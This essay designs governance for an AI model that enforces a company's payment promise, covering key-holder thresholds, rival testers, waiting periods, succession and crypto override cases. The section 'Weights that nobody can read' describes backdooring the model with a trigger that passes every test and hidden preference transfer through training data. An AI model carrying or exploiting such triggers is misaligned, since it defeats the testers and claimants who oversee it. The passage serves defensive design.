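These checks assume that the signers know what they are signing. On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, in the largest theft of its kind on record. Several people had to approve transfers from the wallet. Their screens showed a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets, but their signatures gave the thieves control of the money. The thieves did not need to bribe a signer or steal a key.

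Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, lost roughly $280 million in April 2026. Members of the council that controlled it had signed approvals without understanding what the approvals would allow. There was no waiting period during which someone could have discovered the mistake before the approvals took effect.

A higher threshold is weak protection against this kind of failure, because a false screen can deceive six people as easily as three. Holders are better protected if each one computes the file's fingerprint on a separate computer, with software from a different supplier, and compares it with the published one.

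Suppose someone has replaced version 5 with another file, and each holder independently has a 50% chance of skipping the check. There is a 25% chance that six or more will skip it, giving the false version its quorum. If all nine must instead announce the fingerprint they computed before anyone signs, one careful holder can expose the substitution, so it succeeds only if all nine skip the check, which has a 0.2% chance. A holder could announce a false mismatch to cause delay, but the others could repeat the calculation within an hour or so.

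### Weights that nobody can read

A payment order names an amount and an account, so signers can see what it does if their screens display it accurately. They can also read the new definition of profit. But if the engineers have retrained the model, all 70 billion of its weights may have changed slightly, and no signer can tell from those numbers what the enforcer will pay next year. The fingerprint shows only that the signers are signing the same file that the testers examined.

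Someone could exploit this by training the enforcer to misbehave only when it receives a particular signal. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a trigger that no feasible amount of questioning will reveal. An enforcer with such a trigger could pass every test and still pay nothing once a certain phrase appeared in the company's accounts.

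Accidental faults are easier to find, but testing can still miss rare ones. If a fault affects one case in a million, 100,000 random tests have a 9.5% chance of finding it.

The key holders therefore depend on testers, who in effect become unlisted key holders. If they all relied on one testing firm, that firm would pose the same risk as a shared AI adviser, and it could also block every repair by withholding its approval.

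Letting opposing sides choose rival testers removes much of this power. The company's testers would look for changes that make it pay too much, and the claimants' testers for changes that make it pay too little. The two groups don't have to trust each other, because a fault is easy to demonstrate once found. The claimants' testers can publish a set of accounts on which version 4 pays $20 billion and version 5 pays $8 billion, and anyone with access to both versions can repeat the test. The company may reply that $8 billion is correct under the new definition, but the holders can at least judge that dispute themselves.

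Testers who find nothing provide much weaker evidence than testers who demonstrate a fault. If the claimants' testers have a 60% chance of finding a planted fault and a neutral team independently has a 40% chance, both will miss it 24% of the time. The company's testers don't improve these odds, because they have no reason to report a fault that favours the company. An objection without a demonstration should delay an update but not block it, or the claimants' testers could stop every repair.

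Rival testers also need close access to the model, which the company may want to keep secret. They could work on machines in a neutral building and take away only their results.

The holders can also check how the engineers made the weights. A retraining run like the earlier one, with 10,000 examples, uses about 7.5 million words. One person reading 250 words a minute would need 500 hours to read them, and six people would need about two weeks. Each side could then repeat the training on its own server and compare fingerprints. This works only if the engineers make the training exactly repeatable, which takes extra care because chips running in parallel can round numbers differently between runs.

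Reading the training examples won't catch every trick. In 2025 researchers showed that a model could pick up another model's preferences from lists of numbers the other had written, if both came from the same original model. Anyone checking those examples would have seen only numbers. Repeating the latest training also won't reveal faults already present in version 4. The safest updates therefore change only the text of the promise, not the weights, although the model will eventually need replacing.

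### Thirty days to object

By day 31 the claimants have the test reports, and the machine will not install version 5 for another 30 days. By itself, that delay protects only about $1.6 billion, or 30 days of payments at $20 billion a year. It protects more if the claimants can use the time to make a breach unprofitable.

In the company's example, the public's help raises profits from $60 billion a year to $100 billion. If the company breaks its promise and the public withdraws that help, the company earns $55 billion after lawsuits and bad press, compared with $80 billion if it keeps paying. Breaking the promise stops being worthwhile once the company thinks the chance of withdrawal is above 37.5%. The waiting period makes the threat more believable, because the claimants can organise a strike, go to court or refuse to renew a permit while they are still receiving their money.

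The same 30 days are of little use if the claimants have almost nothing left to withdraw. Once the power stations are running and machines do the work of the people who might have gone on strike, losing the public's help might cost the company only $10 billion a year. The company would then earn $85 billion after a breach, even if the public were certain to respond. The threat works only if losing that help costs the company more than $15 billion a year.

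The claimants should therefore keep some power that the company's success doesn't erode. Permits could expire every few years unless the public renews them, or a foreign court could have authority over the company's assets abroad. The enforcer could also hand over any money it has set aside as soon as someone proposes a change that would lower the payments. If it sets aside a fifth of profits as they come in, it would have an average of $2.5 billion to hand over halfway through a quarter.

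Thirty days may be enough for a court to issue a temporary order, but a legislature usually needs longer to pass a tax. A longer wait also delays honest repairs. A mistake in the definition that misdirects a tenth of the payments costs $164 million over 30 days and $493 million over 90. A fault that sends all payments to the wrong account must be fixed in less than 30 days, so emergencies need a separate rule.

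The machine should enforce the waiting period itself, as resolvers do, because six holders who had agreed on a breach would ignore one kept only by custom. It should also apply the current period to any update that would shorten it. Otherwise a quorum could cut the period to one day and, a day later, install a version that pays nothing.

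## Decide who may replace key holders, change the threshold or act in an emergency

Most of the people who sign version 5 will be gone by the time somebody proposes version 50. Over several decades, key holders retire or die, banks merge, universities close and governments fall. Whoever chooses their replacements can eventually assemble a quorum of their own appointees.

### How five votes become six

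Suppose the enforcer's charter requires six of the nine holders to approve a change but lets any five appoint a successor. Five holders who want to cut the payments are one vote short. If each holder has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year, there is a 34% chance each year that at least one of the other four seats will fall empty, and an 88% chance within five years. The five can then appoint an ally as their sixth vote, so five holders can eventually make a change that was meant to require six.

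The five would lose their power to appoint if one of them left first, but a holder who plans to retire can vote for a successor before leaving. If five holders can also dismiss a colleague, they don't need to wait for a vacancy.

Each side should fill its own seats, and nobody else should be able to remove its key holders. Otherwise, even if appointments need six votes and changes need seven, the company's three key holders and the three neutral ones could fill an empty claimants' seat with an ally and gain the seventh vote. If one key holder takes over another, it should automatically lose one of the two seats.

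### Who fills a neutral seat

The neutral seats are harder, because every way of filling them gives somebody influence.

The remaining neutrals could choose a replacement, as the trustees of Anthropic's trust do. This keeps both sides out of the choice but makes it easier to corrupt the group. The company normally needs all three neutrals, and if it has a 20% chance of corrupting each, it succeeds 0.8% of the time. If two neutrals can pick the third, the company can corrupt two and wait for the third seat to open, which raises its chance to 10.4%.

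The rules could instead require the company and the claimants to agree on each neutral. Neither side could then appoint an ally, but either could keep a seat empty. With one neutral missing, the claimants and the remaining neutrals would have only five votes, too few to approve a repair, so the company could block the repair by rejecting every candidate.

Rival outside bodies could each fill one seat, for example a supreme court in one country, a central bank in another and a scientific academy in a third. Gaining control of all three would be slow and conspicuous. But these bodies have little reason to choose carefully, and a government may control the one in its own country.

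The two sides could also agree on a list of reserves before the deal, while the company still needs the public's help. When a neutral leaves, the next person on the list takes over without further negotiation. But if the list is published, the company will know years in advance whom to befriend.

Staggered terms work with any of these methods. If the nine seats have nine-year terms and one expires each year, a faction that gains control of appointments needs three years to replace three holders, and the claimants can see it happening. But a holder in its last year has little to lose by misusing its key, so its deposit should stay locked for some years after it leaves.

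Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, has a twelve-member Security Council that can change the network's core programs if nine members sign. Holders of the network's token, ARB, elect half of the council every six months, so a faction that won every seat in one election would have only six of the nine signatures it needed.

Succession can also fail by accident. Trail of Bits' *Offchain Labs Security Council Update* (2025) reports that the election program did not check for duplicate nominees, and that an unnoticed duplicate could make the rotation of members fail. The enforcer's charter has to state what happens after a failed rotation. Keeping the old holders in place gives a corrupt quorum a reason to sabotage elections, while leaving their seats empty lets anyone who can stall an election block repairs.

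### Rules that would survive their own vote

Holders can also vote to change the threshold. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) calls a voting rule self-stable if its own users would not vote to replace it. Under a rule that needs s votes, this means that fewer than s members prefer any given alternative threshold to s.

In their model, members choose the voting rule before they know which side they will take on a proposal. Each member knows only its own chance of favouring a change. If that chance is the same for all members, whatever it is, simple majority is the only self-stable rule for an odd number of them. Each member expects to be in the majority more often than in the minority, so each wants the majority to win. Nine such key holders would vote to lower a 6-of-9 rule to 5-of-9.

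The nine holders don't all have the same interests, though. Suppose the company's three holders each have a 90% chance of favouring a proposed new definition of profit, the three neutrals 50% and the claimants' three 10%. By the model's formulas, the company's holders would prefer a threshold of two, the neutrals five and the claimants' holders eight.

| Current threshold | Holders who would vote for a different one | Result |
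|---|---|---|
| 5 | At most 3, on either side | Stays |
| 6 | 6 (company and neutrals, for 5) | Falls to 5 |
| 7 | 6 (company and neutrals) | Stays |
| 8 | 6 (company and neutrals) | Stays |
| 9 | All 9 (for 8) | Falls to 8 |

Requiring six votes is the weak choice here, because the six holders who would like a lower number could pass it on their own. Even the claimants would give up unanimity, since it would block almost every repair they wanted.

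The model assumes that a holder loses as much from an unwanted change as it gains from a wanted one. With the enforcer, the loss is usually larger. When six holders favour a change and three oppose it, the group benefits overall if each opponent loses less than twice what each supporter gains. With five against four, the limit is 1.25 times. Nine similar holders would therefore all prefer a threshold of six if they thought the loss was 1.5 times the gain, and seven if they thought it was three times the gain.

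### A higher threshold for changing the rule

Barbera and Jackson also study constitutions with two voting thresholds, one for ordinary decisions and one for changing the ordinary threshold. The threshold for making that change should be at least as high as the ordinary one. Until 2000, school bonds in California needed a two-thirds vote, but a simple majority could amend that requirement. Proposition 39 lowered it to 55% and passed with 53.4% of the vote.

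In the table's example, requiring seven votes to change the 6-of-9 rule protects it, because only six holders want a lower threshold. A simple-majority rule that can only be changed unanimously is stable for any group, because at least one member will always refuse to go lower and at least one will refuse to go higher. With an odd number of members, requiring all but one to agree is enough. At the earlier odds, requiring eight of nine holders instead of all nine cuts the chance of freezing from 37% to 7.1%.

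Eight holders should have to agree to raise the threshold as well as to lower it. Otherwise the company and the neutrals could raise it from six to nine, and the company's holders could then veto every repair. The same requirement has to cover changes to the appointment rules and to the requirement itself, or six holders could change those first. The drawback is that the company's three holders can block a change even when the threshold is plainly a mistake.

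### Letting the arrangement expire, or never changing it

The enforcer could expire after twenty years, so that nobody has to live with its founders' mistakes for ever. If payments stay at $20 billion a year and a dollar next year is worth 85 cents today, the claimants lose only 4% of the value of a permanent promise. If payments grow by 10% a year, they lose 26%. They would also have to negotiate the next agreement with a much richer company.

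An alternative is to let only the holders' power to make changes expire, while the payments continue. After that date, the company can't profit by corrupting holders, but nobody can repair the enforcer.

An enforcer that nobody could amend would have this problem from the start. If it faced a 3% chance each year of something it couldn't survive, such as its bank closing or a merger emptying the company whose profits it counts, the promise would be worth $114 billion to the claimants instead of $133 billion, a loss of 14.5%.

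An enforcer that the holders can amend could survive those events, but a corrupt quorum could end the payments. If the company's three holders always consent and the other six are independent, the chance of a corrupt quorum under the 6-of-9 rule is 9.9%, and the claimants are better off with an enforcer that can be amended. If the three neutrals act together, the chance rises to 21%, and the claimants would be better off with one that cannot be amended. Whether to allow amendments therefore depends mainly on how independent the neutrals are.

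Arbitrum's records give some idea of how often software needs correcting. In October 2025 its council repaired a flaw about two hours after hearing of it (Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025)). In May 2026 it took nearly three days to fix a flaw in the governance programs themselves, involving the permission to propose changes (Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026)). No money was at risk either time, but a system without an amendment procedure would have kept both flaws.

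### When operators overrode the rules

The people who run the machines a program depends on may be able to change it even when its authors can't. The best-known case is The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. In June 2016 a thief exploited a flaw in it and drained about 3.6 million ether, then worth some $50 million. Under the fund's terms, its code was the final authority. A delay built into the program kept the thief from spending the ether for several weeks, during which Ethereum's developers wrote new software that moved the fund's ether to a refund program.

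In an informal poll weighted by ether holdings, about 87% of the vote favoured this change, although only about 5% of all ether was represented. Most operators installed the new software on 20 July. A minority refused and kept the old network running as Ethereum Classic, where the thief still had the money. Dissenters can split a blockchain in this way, but a bank can pay the company's fifth only once.

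On 22 May 2025, thieves took an estimated $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. About $61 million had left the network before Sui's validators stopped processing the thieves' transactions, which froze the other $162 million, according to CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack*. Recovering the frozen money required a vote on an upgrade that would let another address make two transactions, fixed in advance, on behalf of the thieves' two accounts without their signatures.

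Validators voted in proportion to their stake, the money that they and their backers have pledged to the network. The Sui Foundation, which organised the vote and left out its own stake, reported that 90.9% of stake voted yes. Voting ended after two days. The rules required only that more than half of the stake vote and that yes votes exceed no votes, so just over a quarter of the stake could have passed the proposal. The money went to a wallet with six keys, two each for Cetus, the foundation and an auditing firm, OtterSec. Any four keys could move the money, so no organisation could spend or block it alone.

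In April 2026 thieves stole $292 million from Kelp DAO, a cryptocurrency project, and left part of it on Arbitrum. Arbitrum's Security Council moved 30,766 ether, worth about $71.1 million, out of the thieves' account without their key. According to Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council briefly replaced a program on Ethereum with one that could pose as the sender, transferred the money, and restored the original program, all in one step. The council sent the ether to an address from which only a vote of token holders could release it.

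It used the same method on 30 October to take 8,425 ether and 74.6 million ARB after a theft from the exchange Binance, according to Basis Desk's machine-written article *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026). The two sums were worth about $31 million at that week's prices. A token vote on returning them to Binance met its minimum turnout of 150 million ARB, with 160.6 million in favour, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026).

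### Stolen money and money that is owed

The case for these overrides is strong. The thieves had no right to the money, the victims could have lost all of it, and the changes were public. On Sui, less than 1% of the vote opposed the recovery. The groups also haven't rescued everyone who asked. In 2018, a poll of ether holders went roughly 55% against recovering about 514,000 ether locked by a coding accident, and the ether stayed locked.

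The objection is that the method works equally well against an honest owner. A program moved the Kelp ether without the thief's signature, and the same method could move assets from the addresses of the enforcer's claimants. Sui's upgrade covered only two transactions, but a later upgrade could name others. After the April freeze, several participants in Arbitrum's forum praised the result and asked the council to publish the conditions for using this power. One asked what would stop its use "under less clear circumstances".

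A company that wanted to stop paying would present its plan to the key holders as a correction, saying that the definition of profit was faulty and that the claimants had received money by mistake. Six holders might find that as reasonable as returning stolen ether. Some of those who approved The DAO's refund had invested in the fund and stood to get their money back, just as the company's holders would gain from the correction.

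Once a group has the power to move money, others will try to make it use that power. Within two weeks of the Kelp freeze, families with more than $877 million in unpaid court judgments against North Korea obtained an order to stop Arbitrum from releasing the ether, Unchained reported. The families argued that because North Korean hackers had stolen the ether, it was North Korean property that they could claim. The court later allowed a vote to move the ether to a recovery effort but did not decide who owned it, according to The Defiant. If six holders can redirect the enforcer's payments, the company's creditors or its government could ask a court to order them to do so.

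Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets* reports that Binance offered to cover the legal costs and liabilities of the council members and others involved, with no limit on amount or time, except for fraud or wilful misconduct. That is reasonable for people who helped a victim of theft, but a promisor could make the same offer to its key holders and so reduce the losses that deter them from a breach.

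### An emergency power that can only hold money

Someone must still be able to respond quickly when the enforcer starts paying the wrong account or a thief gets its payment key. The DAO's delay and Arbitrum's holding address suggest a narrow emergency power. Its holders could send a payment to an account that neither side can touch while the repair goes through the ordinary tests and waiting period, so nobody would need the power to install a new version overnight.

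For example, any four of the nine holders could divert one quarterly payment a year for up to 90 days, long enough for the 61-day approval procedure. If six holders haven't approved a correction by the end of that period, the money goes to the account the claimants last confirmed. The company's three holders would need one neutral holder to join them, and at the earlier odds there is a 49% chance that at least one would. The delay would cost the claimants about $196 million on a $5 billion payment, or 1% of their yearly income from the promise. The company would gain nothing directly, because it would already have paid the money.

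The bank would have to build these limits into the account, so that the account rejects a second diversion request in the same year or an order to send the money back to the company. Arbitrum's council put the Kelp ether where only a vote could release it, but the method it used would have let nine members send the ether anywhere.
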